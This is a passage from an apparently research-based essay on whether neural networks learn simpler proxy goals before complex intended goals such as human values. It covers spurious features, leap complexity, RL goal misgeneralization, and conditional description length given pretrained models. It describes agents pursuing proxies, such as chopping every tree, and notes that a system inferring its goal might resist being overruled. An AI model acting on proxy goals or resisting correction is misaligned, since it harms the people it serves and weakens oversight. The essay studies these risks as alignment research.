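The researchers measured the delay as the time a network took to reach a core correlation of 0.95, with 30 runs for each setting. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays. But a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature still slowed learning substantially, so a proxy can delay learning of the intended rule even when it is only slightly simpler.

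Training time changed little with the correlation strength $\lambda$ until $\lambda$ reached about 0.8, and then it rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the spurious gradient exceeds the core gradient only above some threshold, and that neurons are harder to "unlearn" when $\lambda$ is high. The first explanation doesn't fit well when the degrees are far apart. In the 21-bit example, the spurious gradient is already larger at $\lambda=0.52$. There may be no real threshold, because $1/(4\lambda(1-\lambda))$ is a smooth curve that stays almost flat up to 0.7 and climbs steeply after 0.9.

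In experiments with parities of degree 4 and 10, and staircases of degree 7 and 14, all at $\lambda=0.9$, the network also split into two groups of neurons. Nearly all the neurons that learned the spurious feature early kept large weights on the spurious bits throughout training. The core feature appeared later, in neurons that had not learned the spurious feature early.

So learning the core feature did not erase the proxy. When $\lambda$ was high, the decoded spurious correlation stayed high long after the network had learned the core feature, even with a penalty on large weights. When $\lambda$ was about 0.6, the spurious feature faded. The loss suggests why. Suppose the network's output is $\gamma_c f_c + \gamma_s f_s$, where each $\gamma$ is the network's confidence in that feature. Its average loss is

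$$-\lambda\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-\lambda)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)$$

where $\phi(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns an output into a probability. If $\gamma_c=0$, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is $\log(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, or 2.2 at $\lambda=0.9$. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best $\gamma_s$ falls, but only to half of that, 1.1. (*Complexity Matters* gives the limit as zero, but setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives one half.) The proxy keeps some weight because it makes the network more confident in the 90% of cases where it is right.

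This is harmless as long as $\gamma_c$ is the larger number, since the core feature then determines the sign of the output. But in a new situation where the core feature is harder to detect, the proxy is still there and could determine the answer.

The split also explains why refitting the last layer works so well. The new last layer puts much less weight on the spurious neurons relative to the core ones. The gain was greatest early in training, when the core feature was present but weak, and a small amount of balanced data gave most of the benefit. However, half the examples in balanced data are disambiguating, so this repair depends on having some disambiguating examples.

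The order of learning was much less clear with staircases, because the network learned the lower steps of both functions at about the same time. This is a problem for methods that try to find disambiguating examples automatically. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a first network briefly, treats the examples that network gets wrong as the exceptions to the proxy, and gives them more weight in a second run. Qiu and colleagues found that it identified the exceptions well for parities, where the early network follows the spurious feature almost perfectly. For staircases, and for a harder set of image pairs, the overlap between the examples it picked and the true exceptions (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5, and the second run did not improve results on the worst group of examples. Staircases are probably the better guide to real training, since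 their learning curves look more like those of real datasets.

### Changing the optimizer or the network

Developers train most large language models with the Adam algorithm rather than plain SGD. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradient has recently been, so a small but steady gradient produces steps about as large as those from a big one. A constant factor in the gradient, such as $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, would then mostly cancel out, at least when the gradients contain little noise.

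Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared the two algorithms on the same kind of bit strings. The core feature was a staircase of degree 8, the spurious feature was a single bit, $\lambda$ was 0.9 and the network had three layers. At a similar training loss, the results were:

| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Decoded core correlation | 0.51 | 0.87 |
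| Decoded spurious correlation | 0.78 | 0.36 |

Accuracy with SGD was close to the 90% that the spurious bit alone would give on data with the same $\lambda$. With Adam, the network learned most of the core feature and kept less of the spurious one.

Adam didn't solve the problem on images, though. Vasudeva and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. On the worst combination of digit and vehicle, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14% with Adam. Refitting the last layer raised these figures to 71% and 85%. So under both algorithms, the networks had learned a lot about vehicles before the refit, but their predictions still mostly followed the digit.

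Another option is to change the activation function, which converts a neuron's weighted sum of inputs into its output. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues search for one automatically. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function. An outer loop then adjusts the function, a curve of about 50 straight segments, to improve the network's performance on separate validation data.

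The test images combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and both predicted the label perfectly during training. A network with the usual ReLU activation relied only on the digit, and its accuracy on the photographs was no better than chance. With an activation function that the search had optimized for photographs, the network relied on them much more, but with enough training it came to rely mainly on the digits again. The choice of activation function can therefore change which feature a network learns first without changing which one it ends up using. The search also needed validation data in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the method still depended on examples that distinguish the two features.

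For some hard functions, much of the delay comes from a mismatch between the function and the network's design. Teney and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after a maximum, as hours do on a clock. ReLU networks often fit the training examples long before they can answer new ones. With an activation function optimized for the task, networks learned it about ten times faster.

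### What the bit strings leave out

In the model, the core and spurious features use separate bits, but real proxies often overlap with the intended goal. For example, someone who recognizes happiness partly from people's smiles needs to detect smiles whether the goal is happiness or just smiling. Learning such a proxy might speed up learning the intended goal, and *Complexity Matters* acknowledges that a correlated feature can sometimes help a network learn the core one.

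The networks also start with random parameters. Qiu and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of birds in which the background usually matched the type of bird. Networks that started from random parameters failed to learn to recognize the birds themselves. Networks already trained on a large collection of other photographs relied little on the background throughout, and strengthening the correlation between bird and background had little effect on them. The core feature is no longer hard for such a network, so the delay in the model may be weak evidence about systems that already have the relevant concepts.

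Another simplification is that the labels are always right. If people supply the labels or rewards, they may make mistakes in exactly the cases where the proxy and the intended goal disagree, because the proxy is often something that looks good to them. If they misjudge half of these cases, the intended goal fits the labels no better than the proxy. If they misjudge more than half, the proxy fits better, and more data of the same kind will favor it further.

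Finally, the model uses degree as its measure of complexity, and nothing in it shows that human values resemble a high-degree parity.

### When the learner affects its own data

In the bit-string model, $\lambda$ stays fixed throughout training. An agent's behaviour can change how often it meets disambiguating cases, and Shah and colleagues built a small world in which this happens. An agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid that starts with 10 trees, and receives a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. When $k$ trees are left, the chance per step that a new one appears is

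$$\max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+k)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance that a tree regrows is about 29% with nine trees, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best long-run strategy is to stop chopping when trees become scarce. The agent learns continuously, and the world never resets.

At first the agent was so bad at chopping that it couldn't run out of trees, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both required it to chop better. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of its world, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone. The forests recovered, and most copies then had between six and nine trees.

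In a second version, the researchers set the minimum chance of a new tree to zero. The agent again cut down all the trees, and it never recovered. So the agent could learn the intended behaviour late only if the environment let it recover from its mistake. As the agent became more skilled, it produced the cases that distinguish fast chopping from sustainable chopping, but by then the damage had started. The agent may have learned fast chopping first only because its early experience gave it no reason to hold back, so the experiment doesn't show that fast chopping is simpler by any measure.

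If disambiguating levels are rare, designers can also change which levels the agent trains on. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which rare levels hardly affect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case *regret* instead, where a policy's regret on a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward the policy gets. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent pursues the proxy, the adversary can pick disambiguating levels every time, so their share of training could rise from 1% to 100%.

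They prove that this would work if the optimization were good enough. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has zero worst-case regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and on any mixture of levels it later encounters. This holds no matter how rare the disambiguating levels were in the original training set.

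Practical versions of the method gave some of this protection. They estimate regret, store levels where it seems high and return to them during training. In the game with cheese in the corner of a maze, all of them prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the levels were disambiguating, while ordinary training still failed at that share. The most flexible version also edits levels to make new ones. When it could calculate regret exactly, it performed well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

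Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible reward on each level. An easier estimate uses the highest reward the agent has obtained on that level so far. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom did well on disambiguating levels by chance, so the estimate made their regret on those levels look small. With this estimate, the most flexible version of the method performed worse than ordinary training. The method also needs correct rewards on disambiguating levels and an adversary that can find or create those levels.

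## Does a goal with a long description have to be learned late?

Some functions with short descriptions are very hard for a network to learn, and some with much longer descriptions are easy. This is a problem for the argument about proxies, which draws a conclusion about learning time from description length.

Suppose the label of a random 100-bit string is the parity of 20 particular bits. There are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 bits from 100, so a message of about 69 bits is enough to specify the rule. Few examples are needed to learn it, too. Each labelled string gives a linear equation in 100 unknowns, so with slightly more than 100 strings a computer can find the 20 bits almost instantly by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations.

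Gradient descent on an ordinary network can't do this, because knowing even 19 of the 20 bits predicts the parity no better than a coin toss. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that, for algorithms that learn only from slightly noisy averages over the data, the number of queries needed to find a parity of $k$ bits out of $n$ grows like $n^k$. For $n=100$ and $k=20$, $n^k$ is $10^{40}$. In their experiments, though, many kinds of network learned parities of up to four bits out of 30 within 100,000 steps.

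Now let the output be a weighted sum of all 100 bits,

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{100}x_{100}$$

where each weight is an arbitrary 8-bit number. No short program generates the weights, so the description takes about 800 bits. Gradient descent learns this function easily. The average of $y\,x_i$ over random strings is exactly $w_i$, because the other terms cancel, so every weight has its own signal from the first step.

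To learn the parity, a network has to get 69 bits right at once, with almost no feedback until it does, but it can learn the weighted sum eight bits at a time. Learning time therefore depends much more on whether the data give feedback on each part of a rule than on the rule's length.

It also depends on the learner. According to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), gradient descent can learn any parity if the network is contrived to carry out, in effect, Gaussian elimination. Ordinary designs also differ. Paren trained networks for 10,000 steps on 80,000 strings, where the parity depended on half the bits. A plain multilayer network reliably learned the parity for 22-bit strings, while a small transformer (the design behind most language models) did no better than chance on 18-bit strings. With ten times as many steps, the transformer learned the 18-bit case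 perfectly.

### Leap complexity

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proposes a measure of whether a network can learn a function piece by piece. Any function of $+1/-1$ bits is a sum of terms, each of which is a product of some of the bits multiplied by a number called a *Fourier coefficient*. In any ordering of the terms, each term contains some number of bits that no earlier term contained. The *leap* of the function is the largest of these numbers, under the ordering that makes the largest number as small as possible.

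Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function that depends on a few of $d$ input bits and has leap $L$ takes roughly $d^{L-1}$ steps to learn, or $d$ steps if $L$ is 1. The functions below all have degree 14. The last column ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

| Function | Leap | Steps for $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2\cdots x_{14}$ (a parity) | 14 | $10^{26}$ |
| $x_1 + x_1\cdots x_5 + x_1\cdots x_9 + x_1\cdots x_{14}$ | 5 | $10^{8}$ |
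| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1\cdots x_{14}$ (a staircase) | 1 | $10^{2}$ |

They trained a network on the function in the middle row, and it learned the four terms one after another, with long plateaus in between. Their proof is narrower than their conjecture. It covers only certain functions of normally distributed inputs, learned by a two-layer network trained with a modified form of SGD.

The simplest staircase, $x_1 + x_1x_2$, shows why the early terms help. Across all strings, $x_2$ is uncorrelated with the output, because $x_1x_2$ equals $x_2$ on half of them and $-x_2$ on the other half. But $x_1$ is correlated with the output, and some neurons soon respond mainly when $x_1=+1$. On those strings $x_1x_2$ equals $x_2$, so these neurons can learn $x_2$ next.

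A network can learn a long product without intermediate terms that add one bit at a time. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) shows that if the target also contains single terms for $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, the network can learn the product $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ for almost any coefficients. The network learns from the single terms which bits matter, and then only has to learn how they combine.

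With thousands of relevant bits, even that last step could be slow. The 2023 paper gives the example of a function with one term for each relevant bit plus a parity over many of them. The function's leap is 1, so a network would find the relevant bits quickly, but it might then struggle to fit the parity. Human values presumably have many parts, so a network might learn them slowly even if their leap were 1.

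Depth helps with some functions of this kind. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study functions built in levels, with products of two bits at the first level, products of four made from those pairs at the second, products of eight at the third, and so on. A product at the tenth level contains 1,024 bits. They prove that a network with about one layer per level can learn such a function efficiently if trained layer by layer. Under mild conditions, a network with a fixed number of layers can't even approximate these functions once the strings are long enough.

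Functions as hard as parities may also be unusual. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) studies functions that depend on a few directions in normally distributed data. It uses a variant of the leap that lets the learner transform the labels first, and almost all the common examples score 2 or less.

### Are values a sum, a conjunction or a parity?

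Suppose the value of an outcome is a *sum* of 1,000 separate considerations, each with an 8-bit weight. The description would be about 8,000 bits long, but the leap would be 1. A network could learn each consideration from cases where it varies, without first learning the rest. Yudkowsky's claim that values are complex would then be true, but it would give no reason to expect a network to learn them late. Much ordinary moral judgement looks like this. An injury, a lie or a broken promise usually makes things worse, whatever else is going on.

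The fragility thesis suggests a *conjunction*, in which an outcome is good only if every component is present. If $x_i=+1$ means that component $i$ is present, the function that returns 1 for good outcomes and 0 for all others is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1+x_i}{2} = 2^{-d}\sum_{S}\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

where the sum runs over every subset $S$ of the components. All the single-bit terms are there, so the leap is 1. But every coefficient is only $2^{-d}$. With 20 components and random bits, about one outcome in a million is good, and a network that always answers "bad" is almost never wrong. The leap misses this difficulty because it depends on which coefficients are nonzero and ignores their size. In Ren and colleagues' theorem, the cost of learning can grow as the smallest coefficient shrinks, so the guarantee is of little use here.

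Human situations differ from random strings because most of what people value is in place most of the time. At a dinner with friends, everyone is alive, conscious and free to leave, and if the evening goes badly, it is usually because of one or two things. If the other 19 components are all present, the function reduces to $(1+x_i)/2$, and component $i$ alone decides the outcome. The table shows what happens with 20 components that go missing independently of one another.

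| Chance that each component is present | Cases with all 20 present | Cases where one particular component is the only one missing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 36% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 82% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.1% |

Suppose a goal is a conjunction of 20 independent components, each of which is met in 95% of training cases. For any given component, nearly one case in 50 fails that component alone and meets the other 19. Such cases give a network a clear signal for each component, so the conjunction needn't be slow to learn.

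But the signal disappears for a component that is never missing. Boredom and conscious experience, Yudkowsky's own examples of fragility, are nearly always present in real human situations, so a system could leave both out of its goal and still judge nearly all of those situations correctly. It might never learn them, but description length wouldn't be the reason, since the missing component could be a single bit. Fiction and philosophy might supply the signal, because they describe cases that nobody has lived through.

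A *parity* is the least plausible model, because each consideration would have to count in favour as often as against, depending on all the others. Some pairs of considerations do interact this way. In the particularists' example, pleasure makes an innocent activity better and a cruel one worse, which is a parity of two bits. Pleasure would be useless as a guide to whether an activity is good if half of all pleasures were cruel, but most are innocent, so pleasure is usually a good sign.

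The same holds for longer parities. If 20 bits are each $+1$ in 95% of cases, their parity averages $0.9^{19}\approx0.135$ when a given bit is $+1$ and $-0.135$ when it is $-1$. If the bits were evenly split, both averages would be zero. Parities are therefore extremely hard to learn only when the inputs are much more evenly split than they are in human life.

However, the same imbalance produces proxies. If 95% of pleasures are innocent, "pleasure is good" is right about pleasures 95% of the time, and a network will probably learn it before the exception for cruelty. Networks would then learn broad considerations first and exceptions later, so the argument would be correct that training learns a proxy first. But this proxy is part of the intended goal, and the exceptions still provide a signal for learning the rest, though a weak one if they are rare.

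A model trained on unreliable inputs may learn a simpler rule and never replace it with the true one. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings with some bits flipped at random, but kept the labels correct. When the true rule was a random function of a few bits, the transformers typically predicted labels from noisy strings almost as well as possible without learning that rule, because the best predictor for noisy inputs is often a simpler function. Descriptions of human situations are often wrong or incomplete, so a system might score best in training with a coarser rule than the intended one, even if people label every case correctly.

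### People also learn the simple rule first

People have a simplicity bias too. In *From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 87 people learned by trial and error to sort pictures of bees into good and bad. The bees varied in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, with two options for each, so there were eight possible bees. A rule based on one feature, such as "short wings are good", sorted most but not all of them correctly. Two-layer networks learned the same task with each bee's features given as bits.

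Both people and networks were quicker to learn the bees that fitted the simple rule. The researchers also tracked *sensitivity*, the average number of features that would each change the classification if flipped alone. It is 1 for a one-feature rule and 3 for a parity of three features. Sensitivity rose during training in both people and networks.

The early rule also had some effect after learning. Some tasks allowed a learner to start with any of the three features. Among 20 people who eventually mastered such a task, those who had relied more on a feature during learning also relied more on it afterwards, when the researchers hid one feature of each bee and gave no feedback.

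A larger follow-up, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, shows how often learners get stuck. In it, 207 people sorted eight bugs, six that followed a one-feature rule and two exceptions. The researchers trained one network per person on the same sequence of 240 trials that person saw. When the exceptions were mixed in evenly throughout, people at first got them right only 44% of the time, worse than guessing, because they were applying the rule. The figures below show what they were doing by the final test.

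| Order of training | People who had learned the exceptions | Networks that had | People still using the rule alone | Networks still using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 44% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| Exceptions become more common | 65% | 51% | 22% | 19% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

The networks resemble people partly because the researchers tuned the networks' learning rate and noise to match average human accuracy. But changing the order of the examples changed how many learners kept the proxy, even though the correct rule had the same description in all three conditions.

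What learners already know also matters. In a second experiment with 1,027 people, some first practised a one-feature rule on different bugs, while others practised a two-feature rule. With evenly mixed exceptions, 42% of the one-feature group and 51% of the two-feature group used the full rule by the end of training. When exceptions became more common over time, the figures were 79% and 73%.

People acquire complex values despite a bias toward simple rules, so such a bias can't by itself prevent a learner from acquiring them. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, which holds that any learner with a simplicity bias would settle for a proxy. It is much weaker evidence that a neural network would acquire the same values as people. Human values are by definition whatever values people end up with, so humans as a species can't fail to learn them. Values that children found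 too hard to learn would also tend to die out, leaving ones that suit human biases. Unlike a network, children also share most of their dispositions with the adults who correct them.

### Has anyone measured the simplicity of goals?

A measure other than description length might restore the link between complex goals and late learning. The obvious candidate is the share of a network's parameter settings that compute a given function, which Mingard and colleagues studied and which *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a prior over functions. Their formula gives only an upper limit on this share, so it implies that complicated functions are rare among random networks, but not that every simple function is common. Parities on a few bits are simple, yet Barak and colleagues note that the chance of a random network correlating noticeably with one shrinks exponentially with the length of the input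 string.

Another problem is that the claim "networks prefer simple goals" is empty until someone specifies the language used to describe the goals. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any preference counts as a preference for short descriptions in some language, because one can always choose a language that gives the preferred things the shortest codes.

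The forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, an early attempt to apply the idea to alignment, runs into this problem. Its author imagines asking a future version of Siri for a story. Siri could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great writer, and the author predicts that it would copy one because the instructions are shorter. But the author concedes that if the instructions are in whatever language Siri understands, "tell me a story" is equally short in both cases. A commenter adds that building a new agent to do a task can be simple even when the agent's actions would be complicated. The post proposes a line of research but doesn't test it.

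*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a more formal proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Under this proposal, roughly, a system has a goal to the extent that the goal has a much shorter description than the behaviour it accounts for. This could help identify the goal of a trained system, but it doesn't predict which goal training will produce.

The closest thing to a test uses the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how quickly the region of nearly equivalent parameter settings around a solution shrinks as the standard for "equivalent" gets stricter. If many different settings work almost as well, the solution counts as simple. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory behind it to reinforcement learning. For an idealized learner with $n$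 episodes of experience, the best policy is approximately the one that minimizes

$$n\,G + \lambda\log n$$

where $G$ is the policy's average regret and $\lambda$ here is its local learning coefficient. Since $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, the learner should start with simple policies that have high regret and later switch to complex ones with low regret.

In a further experiment, an agent trained with ordinary gradient-based methods learned to find cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, its regret fell sharply and its estimated complexity rose. So on this measure the proxies were simpler than the intended goal,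 and the agent learned them first. It later dropped them, in training with many examples that distinguished the proxies from the intended goal.

This is good evidence that proxies can be learned first because they are simpler in some measurable sense. However, the researchers estimate the local learning coefficient from a network that has already learned the policy, and the result depends on the network and the training levels, so nobody can work out the coefficient for human values from a description of them.

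In other experiments, agents tended to pursue the goal with the longer description. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then tested them with pairs of other objects. The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than on colour. Colour has the shorter description in terms of pixels, because a single red pixel is enough to find a red object.

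Brown and Young also trained some agents on one goal and then on another. Throughout the second stage, the agents still valued what they had learned to value in the first. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could produce quite different preferences.

### What would the argument need?

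The argument could still succeed if its second premise were about the signal in the training data instead of simplicity. Someone making it would then have to show three things, none of which follows from the goal having a long description. Some part of the intended goal must have little or no signal of its own in the situations that training covers, a proxy without this part must fit those situations about as well as the full goal does, and the system must keep the proxy to the end of training.

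Complexity would still matter in one way. The more components a goal has, the more likely training is to leave at least one untested. If human values have 1,000 components, and each has a 1% chance of never varying in the training data, about ten will go untested on average. If the gaps are independent, the chance that training tests every component is only about 1 in 23,000. How much harm missing ten components would do depends on whether the fragility thesis holds for those components.

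These models also treat each component as a single input bit. For a network that receives pixels or text, "she is free to leave" is a complicated function of the input, and the network has to learn to detect it before it can learn that the component matters. That could take a long time starting from random parameters, but very little time if the network can already detect it.

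## How much shorter does a goal become once a model understands the world?

The idea that a goal can be short for a system with the right knowledge is older than language models. The complexity thesis never covered indirect goals, and a comment on the Arbital page describes two systems that would have them. One would model what people want and act on that, and the other would learn from labelled examples and ask about the ambiguous ones. Giving a system this kind of goal is known as *indirect specification*.

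A rule for finding human values could be much shorter than an accurate description of them, because a huge record of what people say and do might supply the rest. Suppose a town council wants a bus timetable that suits its residents. The timetable may fill forty pages, but "ask the residents when they travel and run buses at those times" fits on one line, and the residents' answers provide the other information.

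According to Arbital, nobody knows a simple rule for inferring people's true values from observations of them, or even for inferring a good target for an AI with a limited task. The same behaviour fits many different values. If someone on a diet eats a cake, perhaps they care more about cake than about their health, or perhaps they care more about their health but gave in. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, since one of the simplest is that people always want exactly what they do, which leaves no room for mistakes. The rule therefore needs an account of how people go wrong, and that account may be long too. More evidence won't fix a faulty rule. A system that expects to work out its goal by watching people may also have little reason to let them overrule it afterwards.

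A language model learns much about the world during pretraining, before anyone chooses a goal for it, so the description of the goal may only have to pick out something the model has already learned.

### Conditional description length

The *conditional description length* of a goal $g$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $g$ when the program may use a given trained model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the usual notation is $K(g\mid\theta)$, while $K(g)$ is the ordinary description length. Apart from small constants,

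$$K(g\mid\theta)\;\le\;K(g)\;\le\;K(g\mid\theta)+K(\theta)$$

The first inequality holds because a program can ignore the model. The second holds because a program without access to the model can contain a copy of it. If the model takes up 16 gigabytes, a goal could have an ordinary description of several gigabytes and a conditional description of a few bytes. So human values can have a long description, as Yudkowsky claims, and still have a short one given a particular model.

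To see how this could help learning, suppose the inputs are strings of 1,000 random bits and the intended goal depends on the parity of ten of them. Suppose also that a pretrained network already computes a million features of its input, including this parity.

| | From the raw bits | From the learned features |
|---|---|---|
| What the goal must specify | 10 bits out of 1,000 | 1 feature out of 1,000,000 |
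| Description length | 78 bits | 20 bits |
| Degree | 10 | 1 |
| Rough cost of learning | $10^{27}$ steps | a few hundred examples |

The $10^{27}$ comes from Abbe and colleagues' conjecture about leap complexity. Gaussian elimination would be much faster, but it works only if every label is correct. Barak and colleagues note that if even a very small share of labels is wrong, researchers believe the number of steps rises exponentially with the degree for every algorithm.

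With the learned features, the network can find the right one by correlation, as with the weighted sum of raw bits. The average of the label times a feature is 1 for the right feature and close to zero for unrelated ones. After 200 examples, the luckiest of a million unrelated features would reach only about 0.35. (A proxy that usually agrees with the goal would score nearly as high as the goal itself, so whether proxies gain equally is a separate question.)

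The goal's description gets only about four times shorter, from 78 bits to 20, but learning it goes from impossible to easy. This change comes from the drop in degree from ten to one, and the saving in bits is a poor guide to it. A goal can have a short conditional description and still be too hard to learn. For example, the parity of ten of the *learned features* takes only about 178 bits to specify, but by the same conjecture it would take around $10^{54}$ steps to learn.

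### Where do the features come from?

The example assumes that the network already has the right feature, which pretraining has to provide. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that pretraining can do this when many tasks depend on the same features. In their model, each input has $d$ numbers, but every label depends on only $r$ yes-or-no features. Each task combines these features differently, for instance as the parity of a different subset. One network learns all the tasks at once, with a shared first layer and a separate last layer for each task.

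After pretraining on enough tasks, the first layer picks out the $r$ features and discards most of the rest of the input. The network can then learn any new yes-or-no task based on those features from a number of examples that doesn't depend on $d$. Without pretraining, or with pretraining on a single random task, the number of examples needed typically grows with $d$. In an experiment with 32 inputs and three relevant features, dividing the same total number of training examples among more tasks brought the first layer closer to the true features.

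Text is varied, and predicting what someone will complain about, forgive, regret or thank a friend for takes some of the same knowledge about what people care about. But Collins and colleagues also point out that a feature can't be recovered if none of the tasks depends on it, so a language model might lack a value that hardly affects what anyone writes. Their guarantee also gets much weaker as the number of relevant features, $r$, grows. The error bound contains a factor of $2^r$, so it can't show that pretraining finds thousands of features at once.

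If pretraining misses one feature, fine-tuning (further training, usually on a much smaller dataset) may not have to start from scratch. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a network that has already learned $m$ features and needs one more. They prove that the number of examples needed to find the missing feature is proportional to the size of the input and doesn't depend on $m$. That number is too small for a network that starts from random parameters and has to learn all $m+1$ features.

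At first, the network compensates for the missing feature by changing the weights on the old ones. Those weights reach their correct values only once the network has learned the new feature, so a temporary substitute comes first here too. The proof assumes that the features are unrelated to one another and that the last layer adjusts infinitely faster than the first. When both layers learn at the same speed, fine-tuning can damage the features the network already has.

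*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves and Boursier, 2026) finds a similar benefit in a simpler model, where the right answer is a weighted sum of a few of the inputs. If the pretrained weights already mark the relevant inputs and have the right signs, fine-tuning needs about as few examples as a statistical method designed to favour those inputs. In both models, the amount of later training needed depends on what the network has not yet learned. A very complicated goal can therefore take little further training if pretraining has already covered most of it.

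### How many bits does it take to adapt a language model?

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of conditional description length for real language models. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly brings it to the surface. Here, "alignment" means adapting a model to a task of any kind.

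They define a task by a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule $S$ for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs,

$$\text{score}(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,S(x,P(x))\,]$$

The *task complexity* at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$. The conditional version allows the program to use a trained model:

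$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min\{\text{length}(P): \text{score}(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems without help would presumably have to be very long, because it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. If it could call a language model, it might need only a short prompt.

Like description length in general, this minimum is uncomputable, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them, and others contained a small set of extra weights to add to the model. The researchers counted the script and any data or weights it loaded towards a program's length, but not the model or standard software libraries. Each program's length is an upper limit on the minimum, because a shorter program may exist.

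The three tasks were school maths problems, English-to-French translation, and following instructions. The three models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model's accuracy to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs did little better. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. For instruction following, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly larger than 1.25 megabytes.

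These numbers are small compared with the terabytes of data used in pretraining, but program length rises steeply with accuracy. Raising accuracy in maths from 72.2% to 78.4% required a program about 275 times as long. If the most unusual parts of a goal are the last ones a model gets right, they could account for most of the goal's conditional description.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The table gives the best scores they reached by adapting the pretrained versions, and the program length at which the scores stopped improving.

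| Pretrained model | Task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Maths | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |
| Olmo3, 7 billion | Maths | 67.6% | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo3, 7 billion | Instructions | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |

With random parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 1.1% in maths, whatever program was used. So pretraining made good performance possible, but a short program was not always enough to specify it. The 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 is about the size of the model itself, so a program of that length could contain a complete new set of parameters. That figure therefore gives no evidence that the pretrained model made that level of performance shorter to describe.

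After post-training, the scores were higher, and lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (a little over a kilobyte) barely changed them. This is partly expected, because post-training stores the choice of task in the parameters, so a program that uses them no longer has to specify it. The post-training data also included training examples for both tasks.

These results don't show that human values take only a few kilobytes to specify. No task was "pursue human values", and the score is an average. Suppose a proxy disagrees with the intended goal in one case out of 1,000. A program that follows the proxy scores 99.9%, so the complexity of the task at a score of 99% is no greater than the length of the proxy's description. The rare cases where the two disagree barely affect the score, even if one of them is a disaster. The best program for the largest model also failed on more than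 a fifth of the maths problems.

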